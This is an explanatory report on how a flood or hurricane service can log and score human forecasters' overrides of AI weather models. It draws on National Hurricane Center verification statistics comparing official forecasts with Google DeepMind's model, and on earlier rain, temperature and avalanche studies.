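The agency knew of the mistake almost at once and had told the governor by 8:09. At 8:20 it posted on social media that there was no threat, according to MPR News (2018). The governor passed this on at 8:24 and blamed the delay on having forgotten his Twitter password. The agency sent a correction through the alerting system at 8:45. People who got the alert by phone and did not follow the agency online could have waited 25 minutes longer for the correction than those who did.

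Finding the error took at most two of the 38 minutes, so faster detection would have saved very little time. The Journal reported that, according to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, Hawaii had no standardised system for sending corrections. The FCC concluded in its final report that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. Many calls to the emergency number 911 failed because the lines were congested, so people could not easily check whether the alert was real.

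Hawaii's agency afterwards prepared a template for correcting false alerts and required more supervision of drills. The river town's flood service could write its own correction text in the dry season and test it on every channel that carries warnings. If the service normally requires two people to lower an alert, it should still let the duty officer alone correct a message sent by mistake, because waiting for a second signature would prolong the false alarm.

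## Override logs and how to score them

A flood service can find out whether its forecasters were right to override an AI model only if it recorded each decision at the time, in a form it can later compare with measured river levels. None of the agencies described so far publishes such a log, so the entry below is an illustration. In it, the river town's forecaster lowers the default forecast, a plain average of two models, by 0.2 metres.

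| Field | Entry | What the service can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Monday 17:50, for Wednesday's peak | Which model runs and measurements had arrived |
| Model and version | AI model 2.1, physics-based model 7 | Whether a pattern of overrides belongs to a version no longer in use |
| Guidance | 5.0 metres (AI 5.4, physics-based 4.6) | What would have gone out without her |
| Issued | 4.8 metres | The size and direction of the override |
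| Reason, chosen before the outcome | "AI model too wet over the hills" | How often this reason turns out to be right |
| Observations available | Radar to 17:40; one hill rain gauge offline | Whether she overlooked evidence or never had it |
| Approved by | Shift supervisor, 17:55 | What review catches, and how long it takes |
| Outcome, added later | 4.7 metres | Whether she helped: the error fell from 0.3 to 0.1 metres |

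The software should lock a forecaster's reason for an override once she enters it. After learning how high the river rose, almost anyone would remember their reasoning as a little clearer than it was.

The version number matters because an override that corrects a fault in one version can cause errors once the fault is fixed. In June 2025, ECMWF's AIFS kept producing false rain over the English Fens, and a forecaster who removed it was improving the forecast. After the repaired version arrived on 31 July, the same override could have removed real rain. Pooling both periods under "AIFS" would average helpful overrides with potentially harmful ones.

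### The hurricane centre's public records

The nearest public equivalents come from the National Hurricane Center, whose *Forecast Verification* page links to text files that list the error of each official forecast. The Atlantic files begin in 1970, or in 1989 for the version that includes tropical depressions, the weakest class of storm. The eastern Pacific files begin in 1989.

Companion files split each position error into an along-track part, which measures whether the storm moved faster or slower than forecast, and a cross-track part, which measures whether it went left or right of the forecast track. The split is useful for scoring overrides. In September 2025, for example, the National Hurricane Center put its track for the storm Imelda closest to the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble, but "not quite as fast". The along-track error would test that difference in speed.

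The files contain errors but no reasons. For those, a reader has to turn to the forecast discussions, short texts in which the forecaster on duty explains each official forecast. On the morning of 25 October 2025, Melissa was still a tropical storm, and about 40 of the 50 members of DeepMind's ensemble predicted that it would reach Category 5, the highest class of hurricane. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), the forecaster, Papin, declined to go that far:

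"I am not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty"

The official forecast had Hurricane Melissa's winds peaking at 155 mph, near the top of Category 4. Three days later Melissa hit Jamaica with winds of 185 mph, according to KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025).

This is close to a log entry. It has a time, a name, a forecast, a reason given before the outcome, and some of the evidence, including aircraft wind measurements and radar images from Kingston. But it has no stated default. Papin departed from what most of the DeepMind members predicted, yet the official winds were closer to that ensemble's mean than to any other guidance, and were at the high end of the guidance overall. So whether this was an override depends on whether the default was the ensemble's majority or its mean, which nobody had specified beforehand.

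The track forecast in the same discussion is even harder to classify. Papin placed the AI models at the southern and western end of the guidance and the official track "a little on the eastern side", but then described the official track as giving credence to the AI models. The two statements may refer to different lead times. Someone coding the discussion later would have to guess whether the forecaster had followed the AI models or moved away from them.

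A researcher could recover part of what is missing by measuring how far each official track lay from DeepMind's, since the centre stores official and model forecasts in a common system. The distance wouldn't show the forecaster's starting point, who else agreed to the change, or which reason mattered most when the discussion mentions several.

The error files also leave out some decisions a log should keep. If a storm changes unexpectedly, the centre can issue a special advisory between its regular six-hourly forecasts. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report* that since 2005 the centre has scored the original forecast in such cases, not the replacement. A forecaster who corrects a mistake after two hours therefore gets no credit in the statistics. The centre also scores a forecast only if the system was a tropical cyclone both when the forecast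 began and at the time it was for. Suppose a model predicts that a storm will die on day three, but the forecaster overrides it and predicts that it will last until day five. If the storm does die on day three, the statistics leave out her day-five error.

### The same cases

To compare a forecaster with a model, the service has to score both on the same forecasts, which the NHC calls a homogeneous comparison. Its 2025 report included only models available at least two-thirds of the time, and it dropped the first two Atlantic storms from the comparison because DeepMind's forecasts were not yet available.

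Those exclusions change the forecasters' own score. Their official two-day forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 had an average track error of 53.4 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 km) over all 148 forecasts, but 49.2 over the 135 that the centre could compare with every listed model. Comparing the first figure with a model's average for the smaller group would make the forecasters look about four nautical miles worse than they were. At five days, the same mistake would make them look better, because their average error was 162.0 nautical miles over all 64 forecasts and 168.5 over the 59 that could be compared with every model.

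### Only what the forecaster could have seen

A fair comparison also excludes guidance that arrived too late for forecasters to use. The NHC classes a model as "early" if forecasters have its output before the official forecast goes out, and "late" if they don't. The 12:00 UTC run of the main American physics-based model is late, so forecasters use the 06:00 run, shifted to match the storm at 12:00.

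The shifted run counts as an early model. The centre first smooths the run, then adjusts the storm's strength as well as its position. Suppose the 06:00 run put the storm 30 miles north of where an aircraft finds it at 12:00. In the simplest form of the adjustment, every later position moves 30 miles south, and the new 72-hour forecast is the old run's 78-hour forecast with that shift applied. The centre calls shifted runs "interpolated", and the code for DeepMind's entry in the rankings, GDMI, ends in I, like those of the other shifted models.

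Both parts of this procedure keep the comparison fair. A service that scored its forecaster against the unshifted 12:00 run would penalize her for not using information she didn't have. Using the unshifted 06:00 run instead would give her credit for knowing where the storm was at 12:00, which was not yet known when that run started.

The method is a fair test of what forecasters could have used at the time, but it is less fair to ECMWF as a test of which model is better. If a model's latest run is missing, the National Hurricane Center can shift one that is up to 12 hours old, and Cangialosi and colleagues do not score the 6-hour and 12-hour versions separately. In the center's model list, ECMWF's physics-based model runs every 12 hours and DeepMind's every six, so about half of the ECMWF forecasts in the comparison must rest on a 12-hour-old run.

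The baseline also needs care, because it can affect whether a forecast counts as an override. The National Hurricane Center's plain track average now includes DeepMind's model, while its corrected consensus, a weighted average called HCCA, has no AI model among its listed members. On 30 August 2026, HCCA and DeepMind kept Hurricane Lowell moving roughly west, whereas the plain average turned it northwest. The centre cited this spread as its reason for blending DeepMind, HCCA and its own previous forecast. The forecaster moved towards the AI model if the baseline is the plain average, but the same forecast may count as a departure from the AI model if the baseline is DeepMind.

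Including the previous forecast in the blend also steadies the official track from one cycle to the next. The centre compares models on this as well as on error, because people planning an evacuation need a stable forecast. If the service scored only error, it would count an override made for continuity as a failure whenever it added a mile or two to the error. Forecasters should be able to give continuity as their reason, and the service should then score the change from the last forecast alongside the error.

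### Twenty overrides

Suppose a hurricane service logs 20 overrides in a season. Twelve reduce the track error by 10 nautical miles each, and eight increase it by 20. The average effect is

(12 × 10 − 8 × 20) / 20 = (120 − 160) / 20 = −2 miles

Sixty percent of the overrides helped, but on average they made the forecast 2 miles worse. The average effect would have been zero if the eight harmful overrides had each added 15 miles of error. The service should therefore publish the average effect next to the success rate, and look first at the few large failures. The median effect is a 10-mile improvement, so reporting it instead of the average would also hide the problem.

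This evidence does not yet justify restricting overrides. The effects vary from case to case with a standard deviation of about 15 miles, so the average of 20 overrides has a standard error of about 3.4 miles. The true average could plausibly be from 9 miles worse to 5 miles better. The service would need about 230 independent overrides to bring the standard error down to 1 mile.

Overrides during one storm are not independent. In the discussion about Melissa, Papin noted that a similar number of DeepMind members had predicted Category 5 in the previous cycles. A forecaster who holds back four times in a day for the same reason has made one judgement, and the log will contain four entries. If the 20 overrides came from four storms with five each, and the effects within a storm had a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about as much as

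20 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 7

independent ones. Analysts should group the entries by storm before they calculate any margin of error.

The storm's recorded position is also slightly inexact. The centre scores forecasts against a "best track", which its staff draw after the storm and deliberately smooth. It can differ from the eye's actual position at a given hour by 5 to 10 miles or more. A 10-mile gain in a single case is about the size of that difference, so it means little unless many cases show a gain.

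The numbers are even smaller for rare events. The 2025 Atlantic season had only 23 cases of rapid intensification (a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots, or 56 km/h, within 24 hours), and that was unusually many. Cangialosi and colleagues pool three seasons to judge forecasts of rapid intensification. An AI model may go through several versions in three years, so a service that pools seasons should check that the result holds for the newest version alone. Services with similar rivers could also pool their logs if they define the fields in the same way.

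The choice of score also matters. For rapid intensification, the NHC uses the critical success index, which divides the number of correctly predicted events by the number that were predicted, occurred, or both. The index leaves out the many days when no event was predicted or occurred, which would otherwise inflate every forecaster's score. But it penalizes misses and false alarms equally. Suppose ten floods hit the river town. The guidance alone would have caught five and raised two false alarms, while the forecaster's overrides caught seven and raised 13. The guidance would score 0.42 and the overrides 0.30, even though the overrides caught two more floods.

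| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Index | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance alone | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5/12 = 0.42 | €9.7 million |
| With overrides | 7 | 3 | 13 | 7/23 = 0.30 | €7.0 million |

The costs are based on the town's earlier figures of €1.9 million for a miss and €100,000 for a false alarm. The forecaster's overrides count as harmful under the index, but they saved the town €2.7 million. The service should score overrides using the same costs it used to set its warning threshold, and publish the raw counts so that others can apply their own costs.

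### Overrides in difficult cases

A service should score overrides by comparing the forecasters' errors with those of the logged guidance in the same cases. It should never compare overridden cases directly with the others, because forecasters override most when the weather is hard to predict, and errors in those cases tend to be large even if every override was sensible. Suppose the average error is 60 miles in overridden cases and 30 in the rest. If the guidance would have been wrong by an average of 66 miles in the overridden cases, the forecasters reduced the average error by 6 miles.

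Difficulty also varies between years. The NHC allows for this with CLIPER5, a simple formula that predicts a storm's track from its current motion and the past behaviour of storms, without any information about the surrounding weather. If e_b is the formula's error and e_f the forecast's, the skill is

100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

A similar formula is used to score wind speed forecasts. In 2025, the centre's two-day wind errors in the Atlantic were 37 percent above their average for the previous five years. The storms were unusually difficult to forecast, and the formula's errors were 40 percent above their own five-year average. The centre's skill had therefore risen slightly, even though its errors were larger.

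Cangialosi and colleagues caution that these baselines are less useful for a single storm. Even over whole seasons from 1990 to 2009, CLIPER5 accounted for 67 percent of the variation in the centre's average one-day track error but only 23 percent at five days. For a log of 20 overrides, grouping cases by the ensemble spread at the time is better. The eventual error is a poor guide to difficulty because a good forecaster reduces it. For example, NOAA slides describe Melissa's track as very challenging, with weak steering winds and widely differing model forecasts, yet the official forecast four days before landfall was only 11 miles off.

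Same-case scoring does not account for the fact that the forecaster has usually seen the AI forecast before she writes her own. Official errors tend to rise and fall with those of the models the centre relies on, according to *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) by Local 10, a Miami television station. The station says DeepMind's model probably kept the official forecast accurate in a year when the main American model did badly. A small gap between the official forecast and an AI model may therefore mean that the forecaster is as good as the model, or that she copied it. To separate the two, the service could pick a few cycles at random and have her write down a forecast before she opens the AI output, then prepare the official forecast using all the available information.

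### Warnings that change the result

Judging overrides by deaths or damage would make the service's best warnings look unnecessary, because a care home that staff emptied in time has no casualties, and neither does one that was never in danger. The NHC avoids this problem by scoring storm positions and wind speeds, which warnings cannot change.

A river is different, because people can change its level. Suppose the default forecast is 4.9 metres and the forecaster raises it to 5.3. The operator of a dam upstream reads her warning, empties part of the reservoir before the rain and then holds water back. The river peaks at 4.7 metres. The log shows an error of 0.6 metres for her forecast and 0.2 for the default, although her forecast is the reason the town stayed dry.

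The remedy is to record what the dam operator did and rerun the river model with the measured rain and without the dam's intervention. If the rerun gives 5.2 metres, the forecaster's error was 0.1 metres and the guidance's was 0.3 metres. The rerun can also be wrong, so the log should keep both the observed and rerun levels. Finding out whether the warning also saved lives requires a separate comparison of people who received help with similar people who didn't, as in the Bangladesh trial.

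Warnings also coincide with better measurements. The NHC's track forecasts from 2021 to 2025 were more accurate when American coastal watches or warnings were in force, and the centre believes this is because of extra observations, such as those from aircraft. An analyst who found that overrides worked better during warnings might wrongly credit the forecasters' concentration for an improvement that came from the extra observations. She can use the "observations available" field to compare cases with similar data.

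### Reasons written with blame in mind

A forecaster can blame the model if she accepts an AI forecast that turns out to be wrong, but a wrong override is logged under her name. She may therefore override less often, or give reasons that no outcome could contradict, such as "high uncertainty" or "precaution".

Papin's mention of track uncertainty need not be a reason of that kind. A storm that reaches land sooner has less time to strengthen over warm water, so uncertainty about the track is also uncertainty about the wind. But in that sentence Papin doesn't say which track would have kept Melissa below Category 5. A service could ask forecasters to log that in a form someone can check, such as "landfall before Monday night". The reason in the river town's entry can be checked, because the service can compare the AI model's rainfall over the hills with the gauge readings there. It may find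 that the hills got all the rain the AI model predicted and the river stayed lower because the soil was dry, in which case she improved the forecast for the wrong reason.

Management can help by keeping the log out of staff appraisals and removing names from the entries it gives analysts. It can't promise confidentiality, because a court or an inquiry into a fatal flood may demand the full record.

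The service should also require an entry when the forecaster accepts the default forecast, with the same fields and a reason for accepting it. Reviewers can then examine the decision to accept a bad forecast, so forecasters can't avoid scrutiny by doing nothing. To limit the extra work, the software could fill in everything except the reason, and ask for an entry only when the ensemble spread is wide or the forecast water level is close to the top of the embankment.

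## What the hurricane record shows

Without published override logs, the closest thing to a test of forecasters against an AI model is the National Hurricane Center's scoring of its own forecasts. The centre first used AI models in operations in 2025. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares that season's official forecasts with those of the models that forecasters had at the time, including Google DeepMind's.

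The centre issued 240 official forecasts for Atlantic storms that year. Their average track error grew from 20 nautical miles 12 hours ahead to 162 nautical miles 120 hours ahead, and was below the previous five-year average at every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, the centre issued 298 forecasts and set accuracy records from one to five days ahead, although the tracks there were somewhat easier to forecast than usual.

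### Track errors in 2025

The table gives average track errors in nautical miles. Within each row, all forecasts are scored on the same cases for that ocean. "DeepMind" is the mean of the company's ensemble. "HCCA" is the centre's corrected consensus, which did not yet include DeepMind's model.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: HCCA | E. Pacific: official | E. Pacific: DeepMind | E. Pacific: HCCA |
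|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 42.0 | 49.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 |

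Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecasts from 12 to 72 hours. The gap was less than a mile at 12 hours, but "slightly" understates the difference from 24 to 72 hours, when DeepMind's errors were 15 to 18 percent smaller. For comparison, the centre's two-day error in 2025 was 9 percent below its average for the previous five years. The two forecasts were almost level at four days, and the official one was about 3 percent better at five days.

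DeepMind's advantage started at a longer lead time in the eastern Pacific, where the two forecasts were about equally good up to 36 hours ahead and DeepMind's was better from 48 hours onward. Its error was 6 percent smaller at two days, 27 percent at four and 22 percent at five.

Chance may explain part of the difference between the oceans. The five-day figures come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, and successive forecasts for one storm often share the same error. The Pacific comparison also leaves out the season's first five storms, for which DeepMind's forecasts were unavailable. When the centre repeated the comparison without DeepMind's model, the official forecasts performed similarly against the other models, so the missing storms probably did not distort the result much.

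### Forecasters who had already seen the AI forecast

The table compares an AI model alone with a forecaster who has that model, several others and her own judgement. In one discussion of Hurricane Melissa, for example, the National Hurricane Center described its track forecast as a blend of HCCA, the DeepMind mean and other consensus models.

Even so, the averages allow one firm conclusion about track error. Suppose a forecaster had always put the storm exactly halfway between DeepMind's position and HCCA's. If one position is 40 miles from the storm and the other is 60, the halfway point is at most 50 miles away, and it is closer if the errors point in different directions. The same limit applies to averages over a season. For Atlantic forecasts two days ahead, the halfway track would have had an average error of at most

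(41.4 + 52.5) / 2 ≈ 47.0 nautical miles

The official error was 49.2. The limit is lower than the official error at seven of the eight lead times in each ocean, by a fraction of a mile to almost nine miles. On track error alone, forecasters in 2025 did slightly worse than this simple rule would have.

The rule benefits from hindsight, though, because nobody knew in June 2025 that DeepMind's model would do so well. Wallace Hogsett, the centre's science and operations officer, says in WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) that the season was "all about experimentation", with forecasters adding AI guidance as they gained experience. Forecasters also try to keep the official track steady, which can add to its error.

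The averages also don't show whether any particular override helped. Forecasters could have made ten excellent corrections and fifty slightly harmful ones and ended up with the same average score.

Some human decisions also improve the models' scores. In September 2025, forecasters had trouble predicting Imelda's track because Hurricane Humberto was close enough to affect it. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* describes the first use of a strategy in which surveillance aircraft flew around both storms on the same flight to collect more measurements for the models. If those measurements made an AI model's starting analysis more accurate, any resulting improvement in the forecast counted toward the model's verification score, although people had decided where to fly.

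### Wind speed and rapid intensification

Forecasters did better against DeepMind's model on storm strength. The next table gives the average errors in maximum wind, in knots (one knot is 1.85 km/h).

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | E. Pacific: official | E. Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 24 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 36 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
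| 48 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| 60 | 14.1 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| 72 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| 96 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| 120 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

In the Atlantic, the official forecast beat every model at 12 and 96 hours. Its advantage was clear at 12 hours, but at 96 hours it beat DeepMind's forecast by only a tenth of a knot across 78 forecasts, which is practically a tie. DeepMind's forecast was better by half a knot or slightly more from 36 to 60 hours. At five days the official forecast beat DeepMind's by 1.5 knots, though one regional hurricane model was slightly better than both.

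The official Pacific forecasts had smaller wind errors than DeepMind's at every lead time, with a gap of 2.7 knots, or 21 percent, at 60 hours. Forecasters can't have achieved that by copying DeepMind, but they could have come close by following HCCA, whose Pacific wind errors were within one knot of the official ones throughout.

Forecasters have their best record on rapid intensification. Cangialosi and colleagues report that from 2023 to 2025, in both oceans, official forecasts detected a larger share of these events than the real-time models they were compared with, and had a higher critical success index. But DeepMind's model only became available partway through 2025, so it can't have been in the comparison for all three seasons, and the result is only weak evidence of how forecasters compare with AI.

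*2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025), a preliminary comparison for the 2025 Atlantic season, does include it. The comparison found that official forecasts beat all the real-time guidance on both measures, while DeepMind's result was about the same as an older regional hurricane model's. The official forecasts' lead is the strongest evidence in the hurricane record that forecasters added something to the AI forecast.

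The comparison is limited to the season's 23 episodes of rapid intensification and the storms that had them. If forecasters predicted rapid intensification for a storm that never had any, that false alarm may not count against them. According to the same preview, AI ensembles and better regional models gave forecasters the confidence to predict rapid intensification. The forecasters' success was therefore partly due to the models.

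### How much the track moves between cycles

From 2023 to 2025, official Atlantic track forecasts four to five days ahead changed less from one cycle to the next than those of the American, ECMWF and British global models, HCCA and a plain consensus average. They were also more accurate than all of these except the plain average, which was about equally accurate.

That comparison does not include DeepMind's model. Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the Hawaiian island of Kauai in September 2026, gives some idea of how the model might have done. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), DeepMind had by far the smallest track error for Lowell, but its forecasts jumped back and forth at first much more than the official ones, which moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, thought the official forecast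 had settled on the right track sooner, despite its larger average error.

For Hurricane Isaias a month later, the centre's director, Michael Brennan, gave one reason for relying on the AI models as their consistency compared with physics-based models, whose forecasts had been changing from run to run (KSL, *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*). DeepMind's forecasts may well be steadier than those of many physics-based models and still less steady than a forecaster's, but two storms are too few to settle this.

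### The American global model's bad year

In the 2025 Atlantic season, the main American physics-based model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), had an average five-day track error of 362 nautical miles, more than twice the error of the official forecasts in the same cases. The model's five-day error was the highest in 20 years, according to preliminary figures from Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami. Local 10 reported that the error averaged about 500 miles for Hurricane Melissa because the model kept predicting a turn out to sea that did not happen.

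Official forecasts were still accurate, with track errors 5 to 14 percent below their five-year averages. Forecasters noticed early in the season that the GFS was performing badly and gave it less weight. This is a good example of useful judgement because they had to change their habits while issuing warnings, before final statistics were available.

In the bad year, forecasters did better at five days than a plain average of models, but no better than HCCA, an automatic method that weights models by their past performance and tries to correct their biases. HCCA's average five-day error was 162.4 nautical miles, compared with 168.5 for the forecasters, 173.1 for DeepMind and 189.7 for the plain average.

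At two and three days, the official forecasts were 6 to 7 percent more accurate than HCCA. At those lead times, forecasters could use DeepMind's model but HCCA did not include it, which could account for the whole difference. This is consistent with Local 10's explanation that the official forecasts were accurate because DeepMind's model made up for the GFS. The season is evidence that forecasters can choose well among models, but much weaker evidence that they would have done as well without the AI model.

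Forecasters may also not have discounted the GFS enough. Official five-day forecasts placed storms an average of 120 nautical miles too far to the east-northeast, while the average bias over the previous five years was 11 nautical miles. Giving too much weight to a model that wrongly turns storms out to sea could cause such a bias, but so could a few long-lived storms with errors in the same direction. Cangialosi and colleagues do not give a cause.

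### Who deserves credit for the Melissa forecast

Accounts of Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica on 28 October 2025, differ on who deserves credit for the forecasts. Reinhart, a senior specialist at the centre, says DeepMind's track forecasts were comparable to the official ones or slightly better, and that both were much better than those of most other models. He reports that the official wind speed forecasts had smaller errors than all the guidance up to four days ahead.

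The CNN report carried by KSL describes the centre's early forecast of a Category 5 hurricane as based "largely" on DeepMind's projections. Brennan is more reserved in the same report. "It's not just one thing", he says of such forecasts, and he also mentions forecasters' understanding of the storm's surroundings and physics-based models that predicted rapid intensification.

The timing suggests that DeepMind's model made the right forecast first and that forecasters followed with some caution. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) reports that five days before landfall the model gave an 80 percent chance that Melissa would strike Jamaica at Category 5. The official forecast at the time was for winds of 125 knots, or Category 4, which was already bold for a tropical storm with winds of 40 knots. The winds at landfall were 160 knots. The centre first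 forecast a Category 5 landfall almost three days before it happened.

Google also writes that the model's confidence rose to nearly 100 percent three days ahead. The National Hurricane Center still reported the share of Category 5 members as about 80 percent in its discussion of 25 October, a little more than three days before landfall. The rise may have come in the next few runs, or Google may have counted differently.

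Forecasters predicted weaker winds than most of the DeepMind members did, yet their wind errors were smaller than the model's, possibly because the centre scores the ensemble's mean rather than its majority. Suppose 40 members predict 145 knots and ten predict 95 (both figures are invented). The mean is 135 knots, just below Category 5, although four-fifths of the members predict a Category 5 storm. A forecaster who predicts 140 knots is below most of the members but above the mean, which is the model's official entry in the rankings.

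Waiting to forecast Category 5 probably made little difference to people in Jamaica. In a later discussion, the National Hurricane Center wrote that there was "no practical difference" between a Category 4 and a Category 5 landfall, since both bring catastrophic wind damage.

Forecasters who followed AI guidance also had to choose which model to use. Local 10 reports that ECMWF's AI model was so poor at forecasting hurricane strength in 2025 that a simple formula based on past storms would have done better. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction that reduced the wind errors to a third in tests on the 2025 season, but only for the single forecast, not the ensemble. ECMWF has also asked whether Melissa was too small for its data assimilation to handle properly, even though aircraft had measured the storm well.

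Hogsett and a Google DeepMind representative warned Freedman against reading much into any model's performance in a single storm. Franklin analyzed the whole season and found that the model's accuracy varied between storms, although it was the best guidance overall.

### Preliminary results for 2026

Franklin's preliminary figures run to 6 September 2026 and combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's five-day track error was as much as 30 percent smaller than that of the official forecast, according to Local 10. On wind speed, DeepMind and the official forecast were about equally accurate, and HCCA was the most accurate so far.

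These figures could change. In Franklin's preliminary results at the end of October 2025, DeepMind was the best model for wind speed in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. In the centre's final Pacific figures, regional hurricane models were more accurate than DeepMind from 60 hours onward.

The 2026 figures also stop a month before Isaias, the first Atlantic hurricane of the season. KSL reports that from the first advisory, forecasters kept the official forecast close to DeepMind's and predicted a Category 2 hurricane, while many physics-based models showed a weaker storm on a different track. Three days before landfall, the GFS and ECMWF's physics-based model still predicted that Isaias would come ashore near Louisiana or Mississippi, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026). Isaias struck near Destin, Florida, on the evening of 9 October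 as a Category 2 hurricane with 169 km/h winds.

According to Google, its model predicted the landfall location to within 60 km for the last three days. The firm HurriLab found that the traditional models predicted a landfall time that was more than a day too late, while DeepMind's prediction was within a few hours of the actual time. The centre has not yet published its final verification of the forecasts for the storm.

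Forecasters chose to move the predicted landfall from Louisiana to Florida, which gave people in the Florida Panhandle more time to prepare. This was either a large override or simple acceptance of the guidance, depending on which model was the default.

The AI model was again weaker at forecasting wind speed. Brennan told KJZZ that DeepMind's model had predicted the strength of Isaias less well than the centre's blended forecast. Infobae attributes to him the claim that the official forecast was 20 to 40 percent more accurate, but doesn't give the lead times or the number of forecasts behind that figure. The storm briefly reached Category 3 before it weakened near the coast.

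The model is also changing. Brennan's team sends Google regular feedback, and Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, told KJZZ that AI models can receive updates within months or even weeks. By October 2026 the newest version was WeatherNext 3, so the 2025 scores are for an earlier version. DeepMind's model also did poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific, according to remarks that Infobae attributes to Brennan. A forecaster who always followed the model's track would have made the same error.

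## What other records show, and why people err

National Hurricane Center forecasters usually see DeepMind's forecast before they write their own, so the hurricane record can't fully separate their judgement from the model's. Researchers have also scored official forecasts of rain, temperature, avalanches and rivers against automatic ones. These records also have gaps, but they give some evidence about which human changes to forecasts help, and psychological experiments suggest why others don't.

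### Rain and temperature before AI models

The longest record ends in 2012, before agencies had AI weather models to compare. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues scored the American centre whose forecasters draw rainfall maps for the whole country. They used the threat score (also called the critical success index) to assess forecasts of where at least an inch (25 mm) of rain would fall in 24 hours. For the first day ahead, the forecasters scored 20 to 40 percent higher than the two main American models over two decades, and 5 to 15 percent higher than ECMWF's model from 2008 to 2012.

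Those comparisons somewhat overstate the forecasters' contribution. The model forecasts were three to seven hours older than the official one, and the models predicted an inch of rain over too small an area, which is easy to correct. The forecasters' yearly scores also rose and fell with those of the two American models (correlations of 0.91 and 0.88), so much of the forecasters' progress came from better models.

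Novak and colleagues therefore added a tougher comparison, an automatic blend of several models and ensembles, corrected for typical errors. It was ready about an hour before the official forecast. In 2012, the forecasters and the blend did not differ significantly in accuracy at one inch of rain, either one or three days ahead. Nor did they differ significantly at three inches, the proxy for dangerous rain. At that threshold, the forecasters were clearly more accurate than some single models one day ahead, but most of that advantage was gone at three days.

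The temperature results are more useful for judging overrides because they separate small changes from large ones. For maximum temperatures several days ahead, forecasters chose weights for the models and could then edit the result at 448 places. Novak and colleagues compared the forecasters' predictions with model output statistics (MOS), an automatic correction of the American model's output. Small departures from MOS were common and reduced the error by about 5 percent. Departures of more than 8°F (4.4°C) were rare, but they were usually in the right direction and reduced the error by nearly 15 percent.

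Better guidance than MOS was available, though. ECMWF's ensemble mean, corrected for recent errors, was significantly better than the official forecast five to seven days ahead. Suppose MOS predicts 70°F and the corrected ensemble predicts 80°F. If the day turns out hot, a forecaster who chose 79°F gets credit for a large change to MOS, although she may only have followed the ensemble.

### Swiss avalanche forecasts

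A newer study from Switzerland includes models that use machine learning. *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?* (Techel, Purves and colleagues, 2025) compared the official avalanche forecast with three automatic ones over the winters from 2022/23 to 2024/25. All three start from a physics-based simulation of the snow layers at weather stations. Statistical models fitted to past cases then estimate the danger level, the chance that a layer is unstable, or the chance of an avalanche starting without a person triggering it.

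The researchers had reports of 2,977 natural avalanches and 1,223 that people had triggered. They had no reliable list of places without avalanches, so they used 709 reference points in the mountains to measure how common each forecast was. If one danger step has 10 avalanches for every 100,000 reference forecasts and the next step up has 22, the ratio rises by a factor of 2.2. The larger this factor, the better the forecast separates dangerous conditions from safe ones.

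For natural avalanches, the typical factor was 2.20 to 2.26 for the official forecasts, depending on which model's days the researchers used. It was 2.07 for the natural-avalanche model, 2.0 for the danger-level model and 1.63 for the instability model. For avalanches that people triggered, the factor was 1.53 to 1.67 for the official forecasts, and 1.46 and 1.48 for the two models tested.

Techel and colleagues report that the human advantage is small but statistically significant, except against the natural-avalanche model (p = 0.08). The advantage may be real, but the p-values overstate the evidence for it. Techel and colleagues resampled the avalanche data 100 times for each forecast, then tested whether the two sets of 100 results differed. With that many results, a gap can be statistically significant even when it is only about a third of the sampling uncertainty in either figure.

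The human forecasts also drew on the models. The forecasters meet at 15:00 to prepare the next day's forecast, and they could see the same predictions that the researchers later scored. According to *AI – Avalanche Intelligence at the SLF*, an account of the Swiss avalanche institute's work, the forecasters began in 2024 to consider one model's output alongside their own opinions when setting danger levels, after testing it for three years. As with the hurricane record, the comparison therefore can't show how good the forecasters would have been without the models. The danger-level model also depended on human judgment, because it learned from danger levels that people had assigned in earlier winters.

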